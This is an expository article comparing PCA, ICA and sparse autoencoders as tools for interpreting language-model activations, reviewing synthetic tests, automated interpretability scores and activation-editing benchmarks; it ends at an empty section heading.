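# PCA and ICA as baselines for sparse autoencoders

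## What PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders compute, and the 2022 test on synthetic data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations (internal values) of a larger network to split those values into parts that a person can interpret. SAEs have been the standard tool for this job in language models since about 2023. Older methods also turn data into a list of directions, and they take much less compute. The best known are principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). Researchers can also use single neurons or random directions. Whether SAEs are worth the extra compute depends on how they compare with these baselines.

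When a language model processes a token (a word or part of one), each layer holds a vector of $n$ numbers called its activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers usually read activations from either the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, or the MLP layer, whose hidden units are called neurons. The coordinate axes of the activation vector form the neuron basis. These axes are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept.

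The superposition hypothesis is an attempt to explain why. Call a direction in activation space a feature if it comes with a rule for how active it is on each token. On this hypothesis a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which forces some of the directions to be non-orthogonal. An activation is then a weighted sum

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m > n,$$

where the $f_j$ are feature directions and the $a_j$ are activity levels, nearly all of them zero on any one token. Sparsity is what makes the scheme workable, since overlapping directions interfere only when their features are active together. A set of feature directions is a dictionary, and a dictionary with more directions than dimensions is overcomplete. The practical problem is to recover the $f_j$ when all one can observe is $x$.

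### Three objectives

PCA subtracts the mean from the data, then computes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, as Jonathon Shlens explains in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014). The first eigenvector is the direction along which the data vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on up to $n$ directions. PCA uses only the variances and correlations in the data.

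ICA assumes that the data are mixtures of statistically independent sources. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) presents the version $x = As$, where the entries of $s$ are the sources and $A$ is an unknown square matrix that mixes them. Its standard example is two microphones in a room where two people are talking at once. ICA first centres the data, then whitens them by rescaling along the eigenvectors of the covariance until every direction has variance one and no two coordinates correlate. After that, only a rotation remains unknown (in two dimensions, a single angle). The covariance cannot be used to find it, because rotating whitened data leaves their covariance unchanged.

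ICA chooses the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions should be the unmixed ones. A common measure of non-Gaussianity is kurtosis, which for a variable $y$ with mean zero and variance one is $E[y^4] - 3$. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable that usually stays near zero and occasionally jumps, as a sparse feature does. A few outliers can dominate a fourth power, so practical programs often use a function that grows more slowly, such as $\log\cosh y$. ICA fails if the sources are Gaussian, because whitened Gaussian data has the same distribution under every rotation and so can't reveal the original axes. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) apply the same centre, whiten and rotate procedure to language-model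 activations, and argue that the 2023 comparison with SAEs relied on a poor ICA fit.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, c, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|c\|_1.$$

The encoder turns an activation into a list of coefficients $c$, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_d$, which form the learned dictionary. The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared error. In the 2022 version each decoder column has length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns to compensate. Later variants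 replace the penalty with an explicit rule for which coefficients to keep. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0, the average number of features active on a token.

The researcher chooses the number of hidden units, so the dictionary can be as overcomplete as they like. But no formula gives the solution, so the dictionary has to be learned by gradient descent, and the result depends on $\lambda$, the size of the dictionary and how long training runs.

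### Two examples in two dimensions

Suppose two features lie along the axes of a plane, $f_1 = (1,0)$ and $f_2 = (0,1)$. Each is active on one token in ten with strength 1, independently of the other. Most points lie at the origin, some at $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and one in a hundred at $(1,1)$. Each coordinate has variance $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ and the two are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is $0.09$ times the identity. Every direction in the plane is therefore an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. This means PCA cannot distinguish the true axes from axes rotated by 30 or 45 degrees, and a program would return the true ones only by chance.

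ICA can break the tie. After whitening, each feature has a kurtosis of about 5.1. By the rule for adding kurtoses in Hyvärinen and Oja, the kurtosis along a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis is $5.1(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$, which is 5.1 on either axis and half that at 45 degrees. Maximizing kurtosis therefore recovers the features. An L1 penalty favours the same axes, because writing the point $(1,0)$ in axes turned by 45 degrees takes two coefficients of absolute size 0.71, for a total of 1.41 instead of 1.

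PCA has trouble here because the variances are equal. If the first feature were twice as strong, the variances would be 0.36 and 0.09, and PCA would find both axes. But PCA can only return orthogonal axes. In *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) plots two sharply peaked sources that form a slanted X. The direction of greatest variance lies along neither arm. ICA can recover both arms because whitening removes the slant.

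Now suppose the same plane contains three features, the unit vectors $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $f_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. Exactly one is active on each token, with strength 1, and each is active on a third of the tokens. The mean is zero and the covariance is half the identity matrix, so PCA again cannot choose between directions. This time ICA does no better. Whitening scales every direction equally here, so ICA's two directions must be orthogonal, but no two of the features are. If the first direction is $f_1$, the second must be $(0,1)$. Features $f_2$ and $f_3$ then both project to $-0.5$ on the first direction, and to $+0.87$ and $-0.87$ on the second. At any angle, at least two features have nonzero projections on each direction. Excess kurtosis is $-1.5$ in every direction, so it doesn't favor any angle either.

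An SAE with three hidden units can represent the features separately by using the three feature vectors as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns, with no bias. When $f_1$ is active, the encoder computes $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, ReLU turns these into $1$, $0$ and $0$, and the decoder returns $f_1$ exactly. No other dictionary of unit vectors gives a lower penalty, because coefficients that build a unit vector out of unit vectors must sum to at least 1. The penalty does make the trained coefficient slightly smaller than the true value of 1, since minimising $(1-c)^2 + \lambda c$ gives $c = 1 - \lambda/2$.

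The second example favors SAEs because the dictionary has exactly the right size and the features exclude one another, which violates ICA's assumption of independence. The example also shows only that a good solution exists, and gradient descent might not find it.

### The 2022 report

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up that question in December 2022 in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from Conjecture, an AI safety company. They rejected older methods for a reason that generalizes the second example. They wrote that many of the best-known feature extraction techniques reduce dimensionality and so find at most $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space, whereas a network in superposition has more features than that. They therefore tested only autoencoders and reported no PCA or ICA experiments.

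The counting argument holds for PCA and ordinary ICA, but not for every form of ICA. Ordinary ICA stops at $n$ directions because its standard formulation requires the rows of the unmixing matrix to be orthonormal, and at most $n$ vectors in $n$ dimensions can be orthonormal. In *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011) replaced that requirement with a penalty on reconstruction error and learned dictionaries up to six times overcomplete on image patches. They also proved that this modified ICA is the same optimisation problem as a sparse autoencoder with linear hidden units, no biases, and weights shared between encoder and decoder. In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) give exact conditions under which the data uniquely determine the mixing when there are more sources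 than observed variables.

The argument establishes a limit on how many features PCA or ICA can return, but not how good those features are. A researcher who wants only a few hundred readable directions might be well served by a method that cannot supply thousands. The quality of the features had to be measured, and nobody did this on language models until July 2023.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge measured whether an SAE recovers features that the experimenter planted. They drew 512 random unit vectors in 256 dimensions as the features and gave the SAE only weighted sums of them. Each sum combined about five features on average, with strengths drawn from a uniform distribution. To make the data more realistic, they made the features' frequencies decay exponentially down the list and correlated their activity by drawing the activation probabilities from a correlated multivariate normal distribution.

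Their score was the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature, find the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity to it, then average over the true features:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j).$$

Taking the maximum is necessary because an SAE may learn the right features in any order. A score of 1 means that every true feature has an exact match, while 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.2. Conjecture acknowledged that the measure does not penalize duplicates or learned directions that match no true feature.

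The SAE recovered almost all of the planted features when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might learn meaningless directions that still reconstructed the data well. Below that range, reconstruction was good but recovery was poor, so low reconstruction error does not prove that an SAE has found the features. Dictionaries from one to about eight times the true number of features also worked. MMCS fell only slowly as they grew, though larger dictionaries needed larger L1 penalties. This tolerance is useful in practice because nobody knows how many features a real network has. Other researchers had replicated the toy result by June 2023.

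The results on a real network were inconclusive. The researchers trained SAEs on MLP activations from a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and a residual stream 256 wide. They had no planted features to check against, so they looked for indirect signs that had tracked recovery in the toy data. These were dead hidden units, which never activate and appear once a dictionary is too large, and close agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Neither sign appeared clearly. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead units, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. The researchers suggested several possible causes, including too little training, dictionaries that were still too small, and noise in the activations.

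Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again in early 2023 with a much smaller model, whose residual stream was 16 wide, and with toy data that had eight times as many features as dimensions. They reported the results in a ten-slide deck, *Minor sparse coding update*. The toy and real plots now looked much more alike, and they suspected that undertraining had spoiled the earlier run. Very tentatively, they estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. Their random sample of 31 features includes a full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", commas after numbers, and Greek letters, along with six that they marked as mixing or possibly mixing several meanings. They based these labels on their own reading, with no control. They left it as a next step to show that SAE features have cleaner meanings than neurons or random directions, and their list of next steps doesn't include PCA or ICA.

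Sharkey later posted some regrets under the Conjecture report. One was that the loss divided the L1 term by the number of dictionary elements, which weakened the penalty as dictionaries grew and made good settings harder to find. This may partly explain the finding that larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients. Sharkey also regretted mentioning "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in the 256-dimensional model, because many readers took the number too seriously despite the hedging. Sharkey doubted that SAEs find the features most relevant to how a network functions, since they pick out separable directions and probably split features too finely.

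### Harder synthetic data

For some years, the toy result served as evidence that SAEs recover true features when such features exist, but it used fairly mild superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of features per dimension to 32, closer to the ratio in dictionaries that people train on real models, by placing 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features are active in each sample, independently of one another. The test favored the four modern SAE types it covered by setting their dictionary size and number of active units to the true values.

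With all features equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which enforce sparsity less rigidly) recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained around 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found a match with cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features. In the more realistic setting, where a few features are common and most are rare, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features. All four explained about 71% of the variance in this setting.

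A method limited to 100 directions could match at most about 100 of these features, or 3%. In the realistic setting, even the weaker SAEs matched more than that, roughly 220 to 290 features. In the equal-frequency setting, BatchTopK matched only three. An overcomplete dictionary has room for more features, but training does not always find them. Korznikov and colleagues did not run PCA or ICA on these data, so we don't know how close either would come to its limit.

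Treating features as independent is a simplification, since real ones surely correlate. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a lower-bound test, because an SAE type that fails when the features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on it, TopK reached an MMCS of 0.64 with 20 active units and 0.83 with 100. The other three stayed between 0.31 and 0.50, although they explained 77 to 89% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's lead on synthetic data is an artefact of the simplified setup. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 model, they found that TopK SAEs with parts frozen at random values stayed competitive with fully trained ones.

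## Automated interpretability scores in 2023

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had judged their features by reading examples. Comparing whole dictionaries requires a faster and less subjective method, which OpenAI published in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They then measured how well a language model could predict a neuron's activity from its explanation alone. The method needs only one activity level per token, so it works for any direction in activation space.

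In July 2023 Hoagy Cunningham used automated interpretability scores to make the first quantitative comparison of SAEs with PCA, ICA, neurons and random directions on a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison that September. The paper appeared at ICLR the next year with Robert Huben as first author, so some later work cites it as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

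### From a direction to a score

The researchers took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They ran the model on every fragment, recorded the feature's activity on each token and rescaled it to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activity, along with the rescaled values, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation such as "legal terms and court case references".

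GPT-3.5 then received the explanation and ten new fragments, five of them highly activating and five random, and predicted the activity on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity over those 640 tokens. (GPT-3.5 did this part because the method needs the probabilities behind the model's answers, and OpenAI's public interface did not return them for GPT-4.)

A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one about 0, and typical scores are low. The first five SAE features that Cunningham and colleagues list for one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31. When OpenAI released the method, it reported that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8.

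A low score can mean that the feature has no coherent meaning or that GPT-4 described it badly. One SAE feature scored 0.38 with an explanation about the dollar sign, but it also fired on "£" and "€", so an explanation that mentioned currency symbols would probably have scored higher. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* gives this ambiguity as its reason for scoring features without first writing explanations. The problem is less serious when every method goes through the same pipeline, unless one method's features are harder for GPT-4 to describe.

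The score also depends on which fragments are used. The main score, called top-and-random, uses five top and five random fragments. A top-only score measures how well the explanation predicts which tokens matter inside text that strongly activates the feature. A random-only score uses ordinary text, and with enough text it would be the best test because it would cover the feature's whole range. But five random fragments rarely contain a strong activation of a sparse feature, so random-only scores tend to be low for these features.

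### The first results, July 2023

Cunningham tested Pythia-70M, a six-layer transformer from the research group EleutherAI, with a 512-dimensional residual stream and 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. The SAE for the MLP layer also had 2,048 hidden units, so its dictionary was not overcomplete. The scoring was expensive, and Cunningham ran it on 40 to 150 features per method.

In the MLP layer, SAE features scored higher than every baseline, and neither PCA nor ICA scored higher than the plain neurons. Roughly the first 30 of PCA's 2,048 components tended to be highly interpretable, but the later ones were no better than neurons. Cunningham scored PCA's components from the top of the list, so those 30 made up at least a fifth of the PCA sample, although they are only 1.5% of all the components. This sampling favored PCA, which still did not score higher than the neurons. PCA is still a decent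 option for someone who only wants a first look at a layer, since an eigenvector computation gives about 30 readable directions.

In the residual stream, SAE features did no better on average than the neuron basis on the top-and-random score. The neuron basis did far better than random directions, which is surprising because theory gives little reason to expect the residual stream's coordinate axes to have any particular meaning.

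Cunningham argued that the score was misleading here. The top fragments are those with high average activity, which favors directions that stay high through a whole passage. Some residual-stream axes do this, for instance in text that consists largely of numbers. Suppose such a direction averages 8 in the five top fragments and 1 in the five random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 from token to token inside each fragment. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" lets GPT-3.5 predict a flat 8 for the first group and a flat 1 for the second. The correlation over all ten fragments is then

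$$\sqrt{\frac{3.5^2}{3.5^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.87,$$

even though the explanation predicts none of the variation within any fragment.

When Cunningham scored the top and random fragments separately, the SAE features beat all the baselines on both, though they had not led on the mixture. The explanation that the contrast between the two kinds of fragment drove the mixed score deserves some suspicion because it came after the disappointing result, but it is hard to see what else could produce this pattern. Cunningham also thought the SAE was probably undertrained, since features that several dictionaries agreed on scored higher than the neuron basis.

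### All six layers, September 2023

Cunningham and colleagues then covered the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. Their SAEs had 1,024 hidden units, twice the width of the stream, and they scored 150 features per method with 95% confidence intervals around the means. (The intervals describe the spread across features. They do not cover how much a second training run would have differed.)

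SAE features had the highest top-and-random scores, with a clear lead in the early layers that shrank with depth. In layer 4, the fifth of six, they were comparable to ICA features, and in the last layer they were barely ahead of the alternatives. Random-only scores were much lower for every method, but SAE features still led, again mostly in the early layers.

The residual-stream axes had also lost the advantage over random directions that they had in July. Several things had changed between the two tests, including the SAE training and the treatment of negative activations, and the paper does not identify which of these changes made the difference.

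Cunningham and colleagues suggest that scores may decline with depth because SAEs work less well in later layers or because the scoring does. The scoring could be at fault because later features build on earlier ones and are often easiest to describe by their effect on the model's output, which the protocol does not measure. One feature in the last layer, for example, promotes closing parentheses. Language models that write explanations also struggle with patterns that depend on the previous or next token. If the scoring cannot identify good features in late layers, the methods will score alike there even if their features differ in quality. In that case, the tie with ICA in layer 4 is only weak evidence that the two methods are equally good, and it gives no support to the claim that SAEs are better.

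In the MLP layers, many SAE features were still more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score.

### Why ICA came second

ICA was the best of the alternatives, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to its search for directions whose activity has heavy tails. Directions that match a real feature have these tails. When a direction matches no real feature, its activity looks roughly Gaussian because it is a sum of small contributions from many features that happen to overlap with it.

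They checked the idea by correlating the scores of their residual-stream features with the shape of each feature's activation distribution. The correlations are 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis in the paper's text, but 0.20 and 0.15 in its table. All of these are weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores and 0.15 for about 2%. The correlation with variance was 0.02. This is consistent with PCA's poor results, because PCA ranks directions by variance, but the figure comes from SAE features, not principal components.

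Liu and Han later found a related pattern among ICA components, where more non-Gaussian directions tend to need less context before they activate. Such directions are easier to explain from a handful of examples, so a high score may partly reflect simplicity.

### How even the comparison was

An SAE's encoder adds a bias before the ReLU. In practice the learned bias is almost always negative, so a feature stays at zero until the activation passes a threshold. Suppose the bias is −2 and other, overlapping features push the projection up to 1.5. The SAE feature is then zero, while a principal component with the same direction would be 1.5. This advantage doesn't depend on the feature's direction, so some of the SAE's lead might come from the threshold, which one could add to any direction.

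In July 2023, Cunningham tested whether the advantage of SAE features in the MLP layer came from their learned directions or from the bias, which acts as a threshold. With the bias removed, the features still beat neurons and random directions on the top-and-random score, and a comparable threshold did not noticeably help random directions. On the random-only score, however, the SAE features without the bias were nearly useless for predicting activity. The learned directions therefore account for much of the advantage, but the threshold is important for predicting activity in ordinary text.

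For the September paper, the team gave PCA and ICA a similar advantage by counting only the $K$ most active directions on each token, with $K$ set to the average number of features active in an SAE for that layer. This closed at most a small fraction of the gap. Top-K is only a rough stand-in for a threshold, because whether a direction counts depends on how active the others are. PCA's leading components have the largest variance by construction, so without rescaling they would take many of the $K$ places on most tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for neurons from a much larger test. SAE features were much more interpretable than neurons, even after a top-k step had made the neurons sparse.

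Negative values also make the comparison uneven. The 0-to-10 scale excludes them, and Cunningham and colleagues set them to zero for random directions and for the residual-stream axes. They also describe a PCA direction as active on one side only. This doesn't affect SAE features, which ReLU already makes nonnegative. But the sign of a principal or independent component is arbitrary, so its interesting tail may be on the ignored side. Liu and Han, by contrast, read both sides of an ICA component where necessary. Nobody knows how much the one-sided reading lowered the 2023 baselines' scores.

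The protocol also skips any feature whose activity varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. This never excludes dense directions such as principal components, but it leaves dead and very rare SAE features out of the average, whereas a stricter protocol might have counted them as failures. The exclusion matters most in the MLP layers, where many SAE features were dead or very rare.

The researchers fitted PCA on as much data as the SAEs, but ICA converged so slowly that they stopped at about 4 million activations for the residual stream and 1 million for the MLP layers, compared with 5 to 50 million for the SAEs. They found no working GPU version of ICA, so they used the one in scikit-learn, a general-purpose Python library. One of them later wrote that more data might improve the ICA baseline but doubted that it would help much, because ICA has no room for rare features. The amount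 of data may not have been the main limitation. Liu and Han's 2026 refit used only a million activations per layer, and they considered outliers and the convergence criterion more important.

The ability to return more directions, which the 2022 report had stressed as an advantage of SAEs, does not explain their higher scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE dictionaries half the width of the residual stream scored about as well per feature as overcomplete ones. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but their individual features were no easier to explain. An SAE with 256 directions had fewer than PCA or ICA with 512, so the gap in scores must come from which directions the SAE picks and how it computes their activations. The sparsity penalty is the obvious candidate, and ICA's second place is consistent with this, since ICA also favors directions with rare,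 strong activity.

### High scores on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection, to the score itself, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, so the models retained nothing they had learned. They trained SAEs on these models' activations and had a language model explain and score the features. In many settings, the scores were close to those for the trained models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

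Heap and colleagues suggest that some of the structure may come from the text. Most words are rare, so the input is already sparse, and random weights can preserve or even increase this sparsity. The features differed in a way that the average score did not reflect. In the randomized models they tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

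The result from Heap and colleagues applies less directly to the 2023 work than their paper's title suggests. Randomized versions of small models, including Pythia-70M, scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as models grew. Heap and colleagues also mostly used a different scoring method, "fuzzing", in which a language model sees text with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. Fuzzing correlates with the 2023 score but is a different measure.

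Korznikov and colleagues found that interpretability scores were similarly insensitive in a trained model, Gemma 2. They severely restricted what the SAE could learn by forcing each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The SAE's interpretability score (here the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions) fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. The restriction still let training turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, so the directions were not purely random.

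None of this invalidates a comparison between methods on one trained model. The comparison applied SAEs, PCA and ICA to the same network and used the same language models to explain and score their features. Every method had access to the sparse structure in the text, so its presence alone can't explain why one method scored higher. It is still fair to conclude that SAE features in Pythia-70M's early layers were easier to predict from a short description than principal components or the components from that particular fit of ICA.

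The higher scores suggest that SAE features are easier to describe than PCA or ICA components, but they are much weaker evidence that SAE features are closer to what the network computes. SAEs might score higher simply because they are better at isolating single tokens, in which case they would also lead on an untrained network. Heap and colleagues tested only SAEs on randomized models, and they say explicitly that their result does not show that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features. Running PCA and ICA on the same models would show how much of the SAE lead depends on training. The 2023 results give some reason to suspect the single-token explanation, since SAEs led most clearly in the early layers, where activations are still close to the token embeddings.

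## Tests that edit the model's activations

An interpretability score measures how well a description predicts when a direction is active, but not whether the model uses that direction. For example, a direction that tracks whether a passage is in capitals could score well even if deleting it had no effect on the output. Editing experiments test for such effects by changing an activation along chosen directions while the model is running and measuring how the output changes. If it changes in the expected way, those directions affect the model's behavior, whether or not anyone can describe what they represent.

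### Patching one behavior in Pythia-410M

Cunningham and colleagues ran such an experiment on Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model with a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. The task was indirect object identification, which means working out who receives something. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". In the altered version, "Vanessa" replaces "Bob", so the model should continue with "Vanessa". The aim is to make the model answer "Vanessa" to the original prompt while changing the model's activations as little as possible.

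The researchers first run the model on the altered sentence and save each feature's activity at one layer, for every token. They then run the original sentence up to the same layer and replace the activation $x_i$ at each token $i$ with

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_{i,j} - c_{i,j})\, f_j,$$

where $c_{i,j}$ is the activity of feature $j$ in the original sentence, $\bar{c}_{i,j}$ is its activity in the altered one, and $F$ is the set of features to patch. The rest of the model runs as usual. For PCA, the $f_j$ are principal components and the activities are projections onto them.

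The measure of success is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched model's next-token probabilities and those for the altered sentence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. A greedy algorithm called Automated Circuit Discovery ordered the features by how much patching each one reduced the divergence, averaged over 50 examples, and $F$ is the first $k$ features in that order. Each method had its own ordering, so PCA's best components were also patched first.

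At layer 11, reaching a given divergence took fewer patches with SAE features than with principal components. The edits were also smaller in total size, which matters because a method could otherwise need fewer patches just by making each one very large. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage seems to come from the penalty rather than from the autoencoder itself. The paper also plots layers 3, 7, 15, 19 and 23 but draws no conclusions from them, and its claim about PCA is about layer 11.

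The sparse autoencoder needs fewer patches than PCA partly because its features are sparse. If 50 features are active on a token in each of the two sentences, at most 100 can differ there, while nearly all 1,024 principal components will differ at least slightly. The autoencoder's smaller edits are better evidence in its favor, because sparsity doesn't guarantee them.

PCA does better if the number of patches is unlimited. Write $\hat{x}$ for the SAE's reconstruction of the original activation and $r = x - \hat{x}$ for its error, with bars for the altered sentence. Patching every SAE feature gives

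$$x' = x + \hat{\bar{x}} - \hat{x} = \bar{x} - (\bar{r} - r),$$

which still differs from the target $\bar{x}$ by the change in the error. Patching every principal component gives $\bar{x}$ exactly and a divergence of zero. The SAEs therefore have a minimum divergence that they can't get below, and it rises with the sparsity penalty because sparser dictionaries reconstruct less accurately. These errors can be large. In the smaller Pythia-70M, replacing the layer 2 activations with their SAE reconstructions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 25 to 40.

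The experiment covered one task. Cunningham and colleagues expected the result to generalize because they had not trained the dictionaries for a particular task, but said this needed more work. They also left ICA out of the experiment, although it had scored second to SAEs on interpretability. Results for ICA interventions appeared in 2026.

### Changing one attribute at a time

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an edit to a model's activations changes the intended answer and whether it leaves other answers unchanged, which is harder. The test covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations) with 23 attributes between them, such as a city's continent or language. The paper used Llama2-7B and kept mainly entities and prompts for which the model answered correctly.

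Suppose the model is reading "Paris is in the continent of". The researchers take the features that supposedly encode the continent and set them to the values they have when the model reads "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". They then make the same edit while the model reads "People in Paris speak", and the model should still answer "French". The Cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute correctly, and the Iso score (for isolation) is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two.

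The SAE had 16,384 features for a residual stream 4,096 wide. SAE and PCA directions come without labels, so for each attribute the researchers trained a linear classifier on the feature values and kept the directions with substantial weights. The results table marks both methods as having no supervision. They do find directions without supervision, but the researchers used supervised classifiers to choose among those directions.

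The supervised methods learn their directions from examples of the behavior that the edit should produce. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) trains a subspace to change the target attribute, and its multi-task version also trains the subspace to leave the other attributes unchanged. In the table below, Cause and Iso are averages over the five entity types, measured on entities held out of training.

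| Method | Cause | Iso | Overall, new entities | Overall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 53 | 26 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 29 | 68 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 48 | 65 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 32 | 88 | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE scored eight or nine points higher than PCA overall, entirely because it was better at isolation, which means leaving the other attributes unchanged. PCA changed the target attribute far more often than the SAE did, but it usually changed the others too. PCA did no better than replacing the whole activation, which scored 40.5 and 39.5. Its edits were close to a full replacement, since for most attributes PCA scored highest with the largest set of components tested.

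Leaving the model unedited would also be a strong baseline. Llama2-7B answered about 95% of the selected prompts correctly, so this baseline would score about 95 on Iso and at least 0 on Cause, for an average of at least 48. The SAE's overall scores are about the same. For a city's language, its edits preserved other attributes 92% of the time but changed the language only 5% of the time. It did better on a city's country, where it beat PCA on both Cause (70 against 59) and Iso (40 against 36). The average therefore shows that the SAE disturbed other attributes less than PCA did, but it is little evidence that the SAE isolated attributes well.

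The SAE is also at a technical disadvantage because its edited features must be decoded back into an activation, and Huang and colleagues warn that any reconstruction error makes the method less faithful to the model. It was also an early SAE, trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type.

*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes RAVEL, changed how the directions are picked. It trains the same kind of mask on neurons, principal components and SAE features to select those that match a given variable. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) took its PCA and SAE scores from that benchmark and compared them with a new method, MFA, which also learns its directions without labels but describes activations by their local geometry. With the same kind of mask, MFA beat both PCA and SAEs on RAVEL by 3 to 16 points.

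### Detecting and steering concepts

RAVEL's edits copy values from another real input. Steering instead pushes an activation along a direction, often beyond the values that ordinary text produces, to make the model write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and the easier task of detecting whether a text contains a concept. It used two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

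The detection metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a text containing the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers apply the edit. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

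| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

SAE features did slightly better than PCA on both tasks, but difference in means, the simplest supervised method, beat them both. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the direction. Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, was far better at steering than any of the directions in the table.

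The low PCA score is a fair result for the method Wu and colleagues tested, but it doesn't show that a model's principal components in general are useless for steering. Their method differs from the PCA in the 2023 comparisons. They took only the texts that contain a concept and used the first principal component of the activations on those texts. Because the texts all share the concept, much of its contribution is in the mean activation, which PCA subtracts and difference in means keeps. The first component is then the direction along which the texts differ most, and this could reflect their length, topic or style.

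The linear probe was almost the best at detecting concepts but the worst at steering, below even PCA. So a direction can get a high detection score, by separating texts with a concept from texts without it, and still have little effect on what the model writes.

### How much the choice of feature matters

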